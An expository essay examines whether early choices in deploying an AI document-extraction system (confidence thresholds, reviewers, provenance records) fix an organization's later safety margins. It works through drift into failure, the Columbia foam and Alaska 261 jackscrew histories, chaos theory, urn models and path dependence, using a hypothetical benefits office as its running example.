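# Sensitive dependence on early integration choices when organizations adopt AI

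## Early integration choices and the claim that they set later safety margins

Early integration choices are the decisions an organization makes while it fits an AI system into its work, before routines have formed around the system. They include which supplier to use, when staff can stop double-checking the output, which team does the checking, and how the results are filed. Some safety researchers hold that a choice made in the first weeks, even one that can look routine at the time, can decide how much room for error the organization has left years later. The idea comes from Sidney Dekker, an accident researcher, and takes its name from sensitive dependence on initial conditions, the mathematical property that tiny differences in a system's starting state grow until they are large.

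A hypothetical public benefits office receives 10,000 documents a month, including payslips, tenancy agreements and doctors' letters. An AI system extracts the details that determine what each claimant receives, and it misreads 4% of the documents, or 400 a month. In its first weeks with the system, the office picks a vendor, sets a confidence threshold (the score above which staff accept an AI output without further checking) and names the people who will review the rest. It also decides how the outputs enter the case files, including whether each entry carries its provenance (a record of where it came from, whether an AI wrote it and who has changed it).

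### What a safety margin is

The threshold, the reviewers and the filing don't change the 4% error rate. They affect what happens to the 400 errors afterwards, and the office's safety margin depends on that. The margin is the distance between how the system is operating and the point where errors cause serious harm. Its two measures here are the number of harmful errors that get through and the office's capacity to notice and correct them.

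Suppose, for simplicity, that every misreading would harm a claimant, that reviewers catch 300 of the 400 each month, and that an appeals team can find and repair up to 150 more before anyone misses the rent. The appeals team then repairs the 100 errors that reviewers miss and could handle another 50. Now the office moves a reviewer to other work, and the monthly catch falls to 270. The appeals team repairs all 130 remaining errors, so no claimant is worse off and the office has saved a salary, but its spare capacity has fallen from 50 corrections to 20. If the office moves a second reviewer and the catch falls by another 30, 160 errors get through, and ten claimants a month suffer harm that nobody repairs.

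Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, suggested an explanation for why an office would keep making savings like these. He described work as moving within a space with three boundaries, beyond which the organization fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work no longer functions safely. Inside the space, people have a good deal of freedom to try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the Brownian movements of gas molecules. But management pushes for efficiency and staff tend towards less effort, so the work migrates towards the safety boundary. Campaigns for a "safety culture" counter this movement, but only for as long as somebody keeps them up.

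Layered defences make the migration hard to see because a lapse in one check has no immediate visible effect when other checks back it up. In the benefits office, for example, the appeals team absorbs the loss of a reviewer without anyone noticing.

Rasmussen's account implies that the starting point matters rather little. If pressure carries every office towards the same boundary, an office that begins with a generous margin will still reach it, only later than its neighbour. Rasmussen came close to saying this himself when he argued that people will very likely adapt to a deliberately widened margin and use up the extra room. He recommended making the boundary visible to the people working near it, because "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." On that view, the early choices most likely to last are those that determine what the office can see, such as whether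 entries carry provenance.

### Drift into failure

Dekker built on this work with the idea of drift into failure, a slow decline towards an accident through many small decisions that each seemed reasonable. *Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013) lists five features of drift, which he had set out in a book two years earlier. Scarcity and competition force a constant trade-off between safety and cost. The organization gives way in small steps, each a slight departure from what it last accepted, and treats past success as a guarantee of future safety. Its course shows sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Its technology is unruly, meaning that engineers can model every part in isolation and still fail to foresee how the parts behave together in use. Finally, the regulators, boards and committees meant to keep risk down contribute to the decline, because they face the same pressures and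 help define what counts as acceptable.

The crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000 is an example of these small steps. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* describes how the aircraft crashed into the Pacific after a screw-and-nut assembly that moves the tailplane wore out. When the design entered service in the mid-1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and about 2,550 in 1996. Committees with members from the regulator, the manufacturer and the airlines worked out the standards behind these extensions, and each extension made sense to their members.

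This is good evidence for drift, but early choices had almost nothing to do with it. The original interval was sound, and commercial pressure lengthened it over thirty years. One detail does fit the claim about early choices. Nobody ever required technicians to record the wear they measured on the assembly, so the airline had no series of readings that could have shown a trend. A decision about record-keeping, or the lack of one, had made the problem harder to notice.

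Dekker writes only briefly about sensitive dependence itself. In the 2013 chapter, he says that whether a technology heads towards failure may depend on "infinitesimally small differences in how it all got started", or on small managerial decisions that influence it. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) adds that a system's outputs are then no longer proportional to its inputs, so a grave outcome need not have a grave cause. No one designs a complex organization as a whole or knows all of it, so a person in one part can change something for a good reason, see no ill effect, and set off consequences elsewhere. For example, whoever builds the entry form in the benefits office might leave out the field for an entry's source to save the clerks a click. Dekker's 2011 book seems to put even more weight on beginnings. According to *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*,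 a reader's published notes on the book, a very small event can create the potential for drift while the system is still much simpler than it later becomes.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) have since applied the drift account to the companies that build AI models, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They combine it with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea that a practice that breaches safety norms comes to seem normal when disaster repeatedly fails to follow. They draw on three well-documented disasters (the shuttle *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX), which they say show how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure. Although they write about AI developers, one of their points also applies well to the benefits office. A mature industry has norms built up over decades, often after accidents, whereas in a new technology current practice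 becomes the baseline because there is no other. The airline at least had a manufacturer's figure of 300 hours to drift away from. The benefits office has no such figure for its confidence threshold, so its staff are likely to judge every later change against whatever number it picks in the first month. This is probably the best reason to expect early choices to matter more with AI than they did with jackscrews.

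*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score for classifiers, applies to AI the safety engineering principle that accidents can occur even when every component meets its specification, because they arise from how components interact. The office's model may deliver the 96% accuracy in the contract and the reviewers may follow their instructions exactly, yet the appeals team may still receive more errors than it can correct. Early integration choices largely determine how the components interact, and testing the model alone will not reveal a bad choice.

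### The Columbia foam strikes

Dekker's example of sensitive dependence is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. According to the accident board's summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles before. In Dekker's account, NASA had reclassified these strikes from a flight-safety issue to a maintenance issue, which meant a simpler process that got shuttles ready to fly again sooner. He calls the reclassification a change in starting conditions that eventually linked to the accident.

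The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) confirms that the label changed and that the change mattered. But its history of the foam is hard to reconcile with the claim that early choices set later safety margins. The shuttle's original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding any debris that could endanger the vehicle or its crew. After the first flight, in 1981, the shuttle needed more than 300 new tiles, and engineers took the damage seriously. In 1983, a large piece of foam broke off the tank's left bipod ramp, a foam-covered fitting where the tank joins the shuttle. NASA logged the loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly", a status that requires the agency to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove it harmless. Managers closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, without correcting the cause of the foam loss.

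After that, NASA relaxed its treatment of foam loss in stages. In 1990 it first referred to foam as a "turnaround" issue. In 1992 one office called the damage from a flight an accepted risk, while another said the same damage was no safety issue at all. By 1993 NASA's paperwork described foam debris as "in-family", meaning within experience. In October 2002 the shuttle *Atlantis* lost another chunk of foam from the same ramp. A working group of photo analysts recommended the usual anomaly status, and for the first time after a known loss from that ramp, managers declined to give it. They asked for a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after *Columbia*'s flight. On October 31, eleven weeks before *Columbia* launched, a readiness review formally accepted that it was safe to fly with foam losses. The board counts this decision among those most directly linked to the accident.

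The initial condition was therefore the strict one, and it did not hold. The decision the board singles out came after more than twenty years of flying. Dekker and his co-authors had themselves written in 2011 that NASA converted the issue "gradually". One could defend the example by arguing that any decision is an initial condition for whatever follows it. This argument has some merit, because the board found that the October ruling gave managers a ready way to treat the strike on *Columbia* as a maintenance matter while the crew was still in orbit. But if every decision is an initial condition, early decisions are not special, and there is no basis for the advice to take particular care in the first weeks.

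The foam history does show how a safety margin can shrink while the hazard stays the same. The board notes that foam-shedding remained roughly constant over the shuttle's lifetime, but the response to it changed. In December 1988, when debris hit *Atlantis*, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Fourteen years later, after a similar strike on *Columbia*, which carried no such arm, managers declined to have the crew inspect the vehicle or to request images from elsewhere. A benefits office's safety margin could shrink in the same way while its error rate stayed at 4%.

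### Amplified or suppressed

Dekker writes in his chapter that a difference in an initial condition can get "amplified (or suppressed)" as it moves through the organization, so a small early difference does not always grow. Suppose the benefits office sets its threshold so high that reviewers have more documents than they can handle. They complain, a manager lowers it in the second month, and by the end of the year nobody could tell that the office had started out differently from its neighbours. A missing source field, by contrast, prompts no complaint, and after twelve months 120,000 entries lack it. Dekker offers no rule for telling in advance which kind of choice an office is making, so the claim that small choices can matter, though true, has little practical use.

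He also thinks that small steps may be easy to reverse, which he presents as an advantage for managers, because people defend a minor decision less fiercely than a momentous one. If that holds generally, the office can fix a poor early choice when it notices it. The 2011 article with Cilliers and Hofmeyr, however, describes the conditions of a complex system as irreversible. Both can be true if the setting is considered separately from its effects. The office can restore its old threshold in a minute, but it cannot so easily undo a year of wrong payments or bring back the experienced reviewers who have left. The foam case is similar. Restoring the anomaly status in October 2002 would have taken one ruling, but that ruling would have obliged NASA to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers were counting the days to a space station deadline at the time, and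 the board thought the schedule appeared to have influenced them.

Dekker's chapter also covers path dependence, which means that where a process ends up depends on what happened along the way. Following Cilliers, he lists it as one characteristic of complex systems and puts butterfly effects under another. A system's history can shape its present even if the system isn't sensitive to tiny differences at the start, and the foam and jackscrew cases both look more like path dependence than butterfly effects.

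Two questions remain about the benefits office and real organizations like it. If two offices begin with slightly different arrangements, does the difference between their safety margins grow or fade over the years? And when an office finds out that it chose badly, can it still undo the choice, and how much money and effort would that take?

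## What sensitive dependence on initial conditions means, and what it does not imply

The term that Dekker borrowed goes back to a mishap with a weather simulation. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, had built a computer model of the atmosphere with twelve variables. To examine part of a run more closely, he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. An hour later it had simulated about two months of weather, and the results looked nothing like the original ones. The cause was rounding, though Lorenz at first suspected a weak vacuum tube. The computer worked with six decimal places but printed only three, so he had entered .506 where the first run had .506127.

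Most accounts, including the American Physical Society's, date Lorenz's discovery of the rounding effect to the winter of 1961, which is probably too late. *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reports that Lorenz briefly mentioned the effect at a symposium in Tokyo in 1960, and *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) places the discovery several years before a meeting he attended in 1961.

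Lorenz reported that the differences doubled about every four days until all resemblance had gone, somewhere in the second month. That timing fits a starting gap of 0.000127, which grows to about 1, roughly the size of the numbers themselves, after 13 doublings, or 52 days.

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) explained why this happens, using a simpler model of a fluid heated from below. The model has three equations and no randomness, so the same starting state always leads to the same course. Its state stays within fixed limits, so it must eventually return very close to an earlier state. If small differences stayed small, the system would then keep nearly repeating its earlier course. A system that never settles into such repetition must therefore make nearby states diverge. Mathematicians now call this behaviour chaos, and sensitive dependence on initial conditions is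 its defining property.

### How fast differences grow

The usual measure of sensitivity is the Lyapunov exponent, written λ, which is the average rate at which nearby starting points separate. If d(0) is a very small difference at the start and d(t) is the difference after a long time t, then

λ = (1/t) × ln(d(t)/d(0)).

Small differences grow exponentially when λ is positive and shrink when it is negative. From this, Shukla (2026), in *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography*, derives that a forecast stays useful for a time of (1/λ) × ln(Δ/d(0)), where d(0) is the initial error and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Because of the logarithm, even a huge improvement in the starting data extends this time only a little.

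The logistic map, x → 4x(1−x), shows all this on a pocket calculator, and *Fractal Analysis for Social Systems* recommends it for repeating Lorenz's rounding mishap. The rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, then by four, and repeats with the result. The number can represent an animal population as a share of the most its habitat can hold. More parents have more offspring, but crowding leaves too little food. Two starting values that differ by 0.0001 develop as follows.

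| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.3001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 | 0.0278 |
| 9 | 0.9890 | 0.9976 | 0.0086 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 | 0.4077 |
| 13 | 0.9883 | 0.5002 | 0.4881 |

Over a long run, the difference doubles per step on average, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. Individual steps vary because the rule squeezes values together near the middle of the range and stretches them apart near the ends, by a factor of up to four. Between steps 8 and 9, for example, the difference shrinks. Thirteen doublings turn 0.0001 into 0.8, which is most of the available range. Measuring the start ten times more precisely would delay this by only about three steps.

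### What the start does not affect

Under the same rule, x spends a third of its time below 0.25 for almost every starting value, a property that popular accounts of chaos tend to leave out. The exceptions are special values such as 0.75, which the rule maps to itself.

Lorenz's 1963 paper already contains the reason. He noticed that each peak in one of his variables nearly determined the next, and he idealized the relation as a rule for numbers M between 0 and 1. If M is below one half, the rule doubles it; if M is above one half, the rule doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. This stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it back on itself, so in the long run the values spread out evenly. Substituting x = sin²(πM/2) turns Lorenz's rule into the logistic map exactly. Since x is below 0.25 when M is below one third, and M is evenly spread, x is below 0.25 a third of the time.

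Suppose x were the benefits office's safety margin, and anything below 0.25 were dangerous. Two offices that start with slightly different margins would soon be in danger in different months, and nobody could predict those months far ahead. But over the years each office would be in danger a third of the time, and a small adjustment in the first week would not change that share.

Lorenz made the same point about weather in *Predictability* (1972), the talk that gave the butterfly effect its name by asking whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He proposed that over the years tiny disturbances make tornadoes neither more nor less frequent, and at most change the order in which they and other weather events occur. *Variations on chaos in physics* (2016) remarks that people often forget this part of the message. A note on chaos from the Princeton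 Plasma Physics Laboratory says that butterflies may shift rain in New York from July 30 to July 28, but can't make it snow there in July. This stability of long-run frequencies is a theorem for the logistic map, but according to TIB's *Chaos*, a film about the mathematics, it is still an unproven hypothesis for the real atmosphere.

Lorenz also said in the 1972 talk that if one flap can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one, and that if one flap can do it, so can all the earlier and later flaps of the same butterfly, and those of millions of others. The beginning has no special status in a chaotic system. In the logistic map, a change of 0.0001 at step 500 alters the later values just as thoroughly as the same change at step 0. So if organizations were chaotic, a manager would have no more reason to take care in the first month than in the fiftieth.

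### A system with two resting states

The beginning does have a special status in a different kind of equation. In dx/dt = x − x³, the right-hand side is the speed at which x changes. The speed is zero at −1, 0 and +1, so x can rest at any of these values, but 0 is unstable. x settles permanently at +1 if it starts at +0.01, and at −1 if it starts at −0.01.

Near 0 the difference between two starts grows exponentially, as it does in chaos. Near +1 and −1 disturbances die out, so the Lyapunov exponent for almost every start is negative (−2). The system isn't chaotic, and it doesn't meet the formal definition of sensitive dependence either. Under the weaker of the two definitions in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), every possible state must have other states arbitrarily close to it whose futures turn out radically different. Here that holds only at 0, the dividing line. Starts of −0.01 and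 +0.01 end at −1 and +1, but starts of 0.50 and 0.52, which are just as far apart, both end at +1.

In this system, the push needed to change course grows over time. At x = 0.01, a push of slightly more than 0.01 is enough to send it to the other side. After about four units of time, x has reached 0.5 and the push must exceed 0.5. Once x has settled at +1, the push must be larger than 1, a hundred times what was needed at the start. An early choice behaves like this if it is small when someone makes it and hard to reverse later. The logistic map has no comparable effect, because no outcome in it lasts long enough to need reversing.

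Writers on chaos often quote the old verse in which a missing horseshoe nail leads to the loss of the shoe, then the horse, the rider, the battle and finally the kingdom. According to *Three Kinds of Butterfly Effects within Lorenz Models* (Shen, Pielke and colleagues, 2022), Lorenz said in 2008 that the verse illustrates simple instability better than true chaos. The verse implies that no later small event will reverse the outcome, whereas in a chaotic system later small events can reverse it. Most stories about a minor early decision that led to a disaster follow the same pattern as the verse. Scott Page, who studies complex systems, draws a similar distinction between sensitivity to initial conditions and early path dependence.

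The two kinds of behaviour can occur together. Motter and Campbell describe a strongly damped pendulum, driven at regular intervals, that ends up rotating either clockwise or counterclockwise. The starting conditions that lead to each outcome are finely interleaved along a fractal boundary, and near that boundary the motion can be chaotic for a while before it settles. An organization might conceivably also be erratic in its first months and fixed afterwards. This is probably the most generous mathematical reading of Dekker's claim. But the lasting effect would still come from the existence of two end states, and chaos would only make it harder to predict which one the organization would reach.

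### Loop gain

Nobody has an equation for a benefits office. A cruder quantity, loop gain, is easier to apply to one. It is the factor g by which a difference between two organizations is multiplied in each round of feedback. If d(0) is the difference at the start, then after t rounds

d(t) = g^t × d(0).

Suppose two offices differ by one percentage point in the share of documents they accept without checking, and each reconsiders its confidence threshold once a year. In the office that checks less, more errors might reach claimants, who complain, and the manager tightens the threshold. The gap then shrinks, so g is below 1. Alternatively, the staff who check less might get worse at spotting errors and report fewer of them, and the manager might take the low count as a reason to check even less. The gap then grows, so g is above 1. After five rounds, the one-point gap is 0.17 points if g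 is 0.7, still one point if g is 1, and 3.7 points if g is 1.3. Dekker's remark that a small difference may get "amplified (or suppressed)" corresponds to g being above (or below) 1. The size of the later gap depends heavily on the value of g, which someone would have to measure.

The formula can't hold for long when g is above 1. With a gain of 1.3, a difference of one percentage point would grow to 190 points after twenty rounds, but two offices can't differ by more than 100 because each checks between 0% and 100% of its documents. Real growth levels off because the quantities have limits. Lorenz found the same in weather models, where small errors in the large-scale pattern doubled in about three days and then grew more slowly as they became larger. The factor (1−x) limits growth in the logistic map, and the term −x³ limits it in the system with two resting states.

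A growing gap between two offices is poor evidence about what comes later, because both equations make the gap grow rapidly at first. After that, two paths in the logistic map keep separating and coming close again indefinitely, while two paths on opposite sides of 0 in the other system stay apart. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to follow the offices well past the point where the gap stopped growing and see what happened when one of them tried to change back.

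### Chaos theory in organization studies

In *Chaos Theory and Organization*, Thietart and Forgues (1995) argued that forces of stability and instability act on every organization and together make it potentially chaotic. An organization in a chaotic state should then show the properties of chaotic systems, including sensitivity to initial conditions, attraction to specific configurations and irreversibility. From these properties they drew six propositions, including that small changes can have big consequences that nobody can predict in the long term, and that similar actions should never lead to the same result, whether in two organizations or in the same organization at different times.

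Their "irreversibility" seems to mean mainly that an organization can't repeat a result, not that it is stuck with one. A chaotic system never repeats itself exactly, but it keeps returning close to states it has left. The "attraction to specific configurations" sounds more like something that could hold an organization in place, but they identify these configurations with strange attractors, the bounded regions within which chaotic systems move. A system on a strange attractor stays in the region without coming to rest there.

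Later applied writing often conflated these ideas. In *Exploring the science of complexity*, a working paper for aid organizations, Ramalingam, Jones and colleagues (2008) illustrate sensitivity to initial conditions with a ball that drops onto the edge of a razor blade and falls to the left or the right. Under the same heading, they discuss path dependence, lock-in and the QWERTY keyboard. The razor blade example is a good illustration of a dividing line between two resting states, but it represents chaos poorly because the ball doesn't return to the edge. Ramalingam and colleagues also acknowledge that many people who invoke the butterfly effect have no formal model and aim for a qualitative understanding.

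Goldberg and Markóczy, in *Complex Rhetoric and Simple Games*, made this lack of a model their main complaint about chaos theory in management. Writers assumed that organizations were sensitive to small differences because they contain nonlinear feedback, meaning feedback whose effects are out of proportion to its causes. Nonlinearity alone doesn't make a system sensitive, though *Unraveling the Butterfly Effects in Social Dynamics* (2023) still attributes the sensitivity of chaotic and complex systems to it. If the 4 in the logistic map becomes 3.2, the rule is as nonlinear as before, yet x ends up alternating between 0.513 and 0.799 from almost any starting value. Calling an organization chaotic would require knowing which of these cases it resembles, and that takes a model with measured values. Goldberg and Markóczy quote the social theorist Jon Elster, who thought that chaos in a model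 was of little interest unless there was already a reason to believe the model.

Even truly chaotic systems can be predicted for a time. The motions of the earth, moon and sun are chaotic, and nobody can say when the moon will rise over London a million years from now, but astronomers can predict moonrise accurately for years ahead. Someone who calls an organization chaotic without estimating how fast differences grow hasn't said whether its future becomes unpredictable after a week or after a century. People in an organization can also think about where it is heading and act on that, unlike the simple agents in standard complexity models.

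The best reply to the critics is that some researchers did take measurements. Goldberg and Markóczy single out studies by Richards (1990) and by Cheng and Van de Ven (1996), who removed every linear relationship from their data and examined the remaining variation. Some of it was not random and had the form that nonlinear dynamics produce. This is better than metaphor, but the evidence is limited. Researchers who filter out everything except the pattern they are looking for will find that pattern, however small it is, and it could have entered at any stage from data collection onwards. Finding chaos in a data series also would not show that an initial decision had fixed the outcome.

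Goldberg and Markóczy give an example of a small difference having a large effect without chaos. Typists want to learn the keyboard layout that most manufacturers produce, and manufacturers want to produce the layout that most typists know. A few early preferences can determine whether everyone ends up with QWERTY or its rival, Dvorak. Goldberg and Markóczy call this model linear, which is imprecise because a strictly linear equation can't have exactly two separate resting states. The example is still sound, and it works like dx/dt = x − x³.

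They then suggest that the type of butterfly effect hardly matters, because people can measure starting conditions only roughly. That is reasonable for forecasting, since an observer who can't tell +0.01 from −0.01 can't predict the outcome in either case. But the type matters a good deal for a safety margin. If the benefits office behaved like the logistic map, a badly chosen threshold would leave no lasting mark, and the office should spread its attention evenly over the years. If it behaved like the keyboard market, an hour's thought in the first week could save it a later correction that would take a hundred times as long.

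## How path dependence and lock-in work

The equation with two resting states explains how a small early difference can last, but it doesn't include chance. Much of what happens in an office depends on chance, such as a reviewer falling ill or one supplier returning a call before another. The standard model of path dependence that includes chance is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour.

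In the benefits office, a red ball could represent a case where a clerk checked an odd-looking AI output against the original document, and a blue ball a case where the clerk accepted it without checking. Each new clerk picks an earlier case at random and does the same, adding another case for others to copy.

The expected final share of red always equals its current share. An urn with R red balls among N gains another red one with probability R/N, so the expected share after the draw is (R + R/N)/(N + 1), which equals R/N. A red first draw leaves two red balls and one blue, which raises the expected final share of red from 1/2 to 2/3, while a blue one lowers it to 1/3. The colour of the first draw therefore makes a difference of 33 percentage points to the expected final share. When the urn holds 100 balls, the colour of the next draw makes a difference of 1/101, or about one point, and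 from then on the share rarely moves by more than ten points. Before the first draw, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

In the urn model, an early difference persists on average but doesn't grow, contrary to how people often describe it. If two urns differ in their first draw, their red shares are 33 points apart after that draw and remain 33 points apart on average. This corresponds to a loop gain of exactly 1, which means copying is just strong enough to keep the difference from fading. The first draw matters so much because the urn is nearly empty when it happens.

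### Arthur's competing technologies

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper behind economist W. Brian Arthur's much-cited 1989 article, presents a model in which a lead does grow. Two technologies compete, and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Half the buyers naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. They choose one at a time, in random order, and each keeps what it chose.

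Suppose the buyers are benefits offices and the technologies are two document readers, A and B. Offices that receive mostly printed documents prefer A, and offices that receive mostly handwritten ones prefer B. Each office values its preferred product at 10 points and the other at 5. Each earlier sale of a product adds 2 points to its value, because the supplier learns from every customer.

At first every office takes its favourite, so A's lead over B is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each choice. Once A leads by three, the extra 6 points outweigh the 5-point preference for B, so every later office picks A, even those with mostly handwritten letters. On average, one product takes over the market after nine offices have chosen. Each product starts with a 1/2 chance of winning, but if the first office happens to pick A, A's chance rises to 2/3.

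The result also becomes harder to change. If the first three offices all pick A, the next office with handwritten documents values A at 11 points and B at 10, so a discount worth slightly more than one point would still get it to choose B. After 100 sales of A and none of B, the discount would have to exceed 195 points. This is lock-in, a state people don't leave, even for a better one, because leaving costs too much.

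The winner can also be the worse product. Suppose each sale of B adds 3 points to its value, while each sale of A still adds 2. A still wins the market if the first three buyers are all print offices, which happens one time in eight. After 100 sales, A is worth 210 points to a print office, but B would have been worth 305 after the same number.

Some technologies have increasing returns, meaning that they become more attractive as more people adopt them. Arthur concludes that markets for such technologies may end up with an inferior one, that small incentives may fail to shift them, and that nobody can predict the winner from supply and demand alone. Small early events don't average out in these markets. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, becomes less attractive as its use spreads, because the good dam sites run out. A lead then sends later buyers to the rival, and early luck soon stops mattering.

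Arthur uses "small events" to mean whatever an observer of the market doesn't know, which in this model is the order in which buyers arrive. An event can therefore be small even if the people involved planned it carefully. Arthur also assumes that buyers can't wait, can't switch later and don't consider what others will do after them, and that suppliers can't cut prices to win an early lead. He chose these assumptions to keep the analysis simple, but critics have since argued that the lock-in depends on them.

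### Page's distinctions

Page (2006) wrote in *Path Dependence* that the term had become little more than a trendy way to say that history matters. Page used urn models to separate several claims that people had conflated.

In one of Page's variants, each drawn ball goes back with a ball of the opposite colour. The first draw still affects the second, because after a red draw the chance of another red is only 1/3. Yet the shares of the two colours always tend towards half and half. History therefore affects individual outcomes but not the long-run equilibrium, which is Page's term for the pattern of outcomes that a process settles into. He thinks that scholars often find evidence that history affects individual outcomes and then claim that it affects the equilibrium.

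He considers the claim about the long run hard to establish because of the Ergodic Theorem, which applies to a process with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If the process can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route, its long-run pattern is the same wherever it started. Suppose a strict benefits office turns lax with a probability of 10% a year, and a lax one turns strict with a probability of 5%. In the long run, each office is lax two-thirds of the time, however it began. But an office that began lax is 44 percentage points more likely to be lax after five years than one that began strict, and still 4 points more likely after twenty. Five years is a long time when a safety margin is at stake, so an early choice can matter a great deal without affecting the long-run equilibrium.

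Page also distinguishes the order of events from their number. In the Pólya urn, three red draws followed by a blue one leave the same contents as a blue draw followed by three red ones. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path", because the outcome depends on which events occur but not on their order. If habits in the benefits office worked like this, a hundred careful decisions in the second year would make up for a hundred careless ones in the first.

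The order of events matters only if early events gain weight over time. In one of Page's urns, the first ball drawn determines the colour of about half of all the balls ever added, the second determines about a quarter, and so on. Something similar could happen in an organization if it builds other arrangements around the first ones. Once the office has written its training course, monthly reports and staffing plan around the careless habits of the first year, a hundred careful decisions won't offset those habits.

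Page also shows that increasing returns are neither sufficient nor necessary for long-run outcomes to depend on history. A century ago, petrol, steam and electric cars all had increasing returns, and electric cars at first outsold petrol ones. But petrol was easier to get to farms, which mattered in a mostly rural country, and its returns rose much faster. Page thinks that if history were rerun a million times, petrol would win nearly every time.

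He uses an urn with four colours to show that increasing returns aren't necessary. Drawing a red ball adds a maroon one and drawing a maroon ball adds a red one. Green and brown likewise support each other. Drawing any colour makes that colour less likely next time, so there are no increasing returns. Yet if someone painted the maroon balls red and the brown ones green, the result would be a Pólya urn. Practices in an office can support each other in the same way. Accepting more documents without checking them lets the office cut reviewers, and having fewer reviewers is a reason to accept more documents unchecked.

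Page argues that history usually matters because one choice crowds out another. In his reworking of the QWERTY story, someone who owns one typewriter has little use for a second, and a rival layout becomes less worth learning as QWERTY spreads. If each sale of a QWERTY typewriter made QWERTY more useful without affecting its rival, people would eventually buy both. Limits on money, time, space and attention all cause this crowding out. If the benefits office could cheaply run two document readers side by side, it would hardly matter which one it had bought first.

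Page considers it a mistake to equate early path dependence with sensitivity to initial conditions. He uses the latter term only for deterministic systems, where the starting point determines everything that follows. In early path dependence, chance events near the beginning change the odds of later events but don't determine them. His example is common law, where courts give weight to earlier decisions but sometimes overturn them. Similarly, a quarter of Pólya urns whose first draw is red still end up mostly blue. For the same reason, the history of a single office can't show that its early choices set its later safety margin. A researcher would need to compare many offices that started differently, and some of those that started carelessly would end up careful.

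### From markets to organizations

Arthur's model describes many buyers who each choose once, whereas an organization makes similar decisions repeatedly and its managers can order a change. *Organizational Path Dependence*, by Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, adapts the theory to organizations by dividing the process into three phases.

In the preformation phase, the organization has many options, though its existing rules and culture already narrow them somewhat. One decision then happens to set off self-reinforcement, in which choosing a course of action makes choosing it again more likely or more rewarding. This begins the formation phase, during which a dominant pattern emerges and alternatives become steadily harder to adopt. In the lock-in phase, the organization keeps repeating the pattern even when something better is available. Sydow and his co-authors compare this phase to a corridor,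 because people still vary how they carry out the fixed pattern.

The decision that starts the process can be large. In the contest between the video formats VHS and Beta, they think the crucial step was an agreement between Matsushita, which backed VHS, and the major Hollywood studios to secure a supply of films.

They name four mechanisms of self-reinforcement, and the benefits office could experience all of them:

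- **Coordination:** a rule saves more effort as more people follow it. If every team treats a score of 90 as safe, a team that uses 95 causes confusion whenever it hands over a case.
- **Complementarity:** practices become more valuable in combination, as when the office designs its appeals procedure around the errors that one particular product tends to make.
- **Learning:** staff get faster at what they do often, so any alternative looks slow by comparison.
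- **Adaptive expectations:** people adopt a practice because they expect their colleagues to adopt it and don't want to be the odd one out.

These mechanisms bring benefits at first, so nobody resists them, but they cause trouble when circumstances change. Sydow and his co-authors cite Polaroid, whose managers had great difficulty turning new research priorities into an ability to develop new products. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) later called such a turn from advantage to disadvantage a "rationality shift" in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*. They also stress that path dependence is the exception and that most decisions never set off self-reinforcement.

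They say nobody can tell during the first phase whether a particular decision will do so. But a manager can at least look for signs of the four mechanisms. A threshold is probably easy to change while one clerk uses it in private, but probably not once six teams, a training course and an appeals procedure rely on it.

Other scholars wanted a narrower definition. Vergne and Durand (2010), in *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, objected that it was still unclear why path dependence occurs in some cases and not others, and how anyone could support a claim about it with evidence. Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010), in *Path Dependence or Path Creation?*, summarize Vergne and Durand's requirements for path dependence: the starting conditions must have little influence, a chance event must select the path, self-reinforcement must keep the process on it, and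 lock-in must follow unless an outside shock intervenes.

The condition about weak starting conditions excludes deterministic processes that are highly sensitive to how they begin, so under this definition a process can't show both path dependence and the sensitive dependence that Dekker writes about. The requirement of chance would also exclude many AI purchases. If an office picks a vendor because its ministry already has a contract with the company, the choice wasn't made by chance, so it wouldn't count as path dependence even if the office can never leave the vendor.

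Vergne and Durand also hold that case studies can't test for path dependence, because a researcher can always interpret the facts to fit. They recommend simulations, experiments and counterfactual models instead. Garud and colleagues reply that whoever builds a simulation also decides what counts as a starting condition or a shock. That is a fair point about simulations, but it doesn't strengthen the case studies. By Vergne and Durand's standard, the histories of the shuttle foam and the airliner's jackscrew couldn't establish path dependence.

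### Imprinting and inertia

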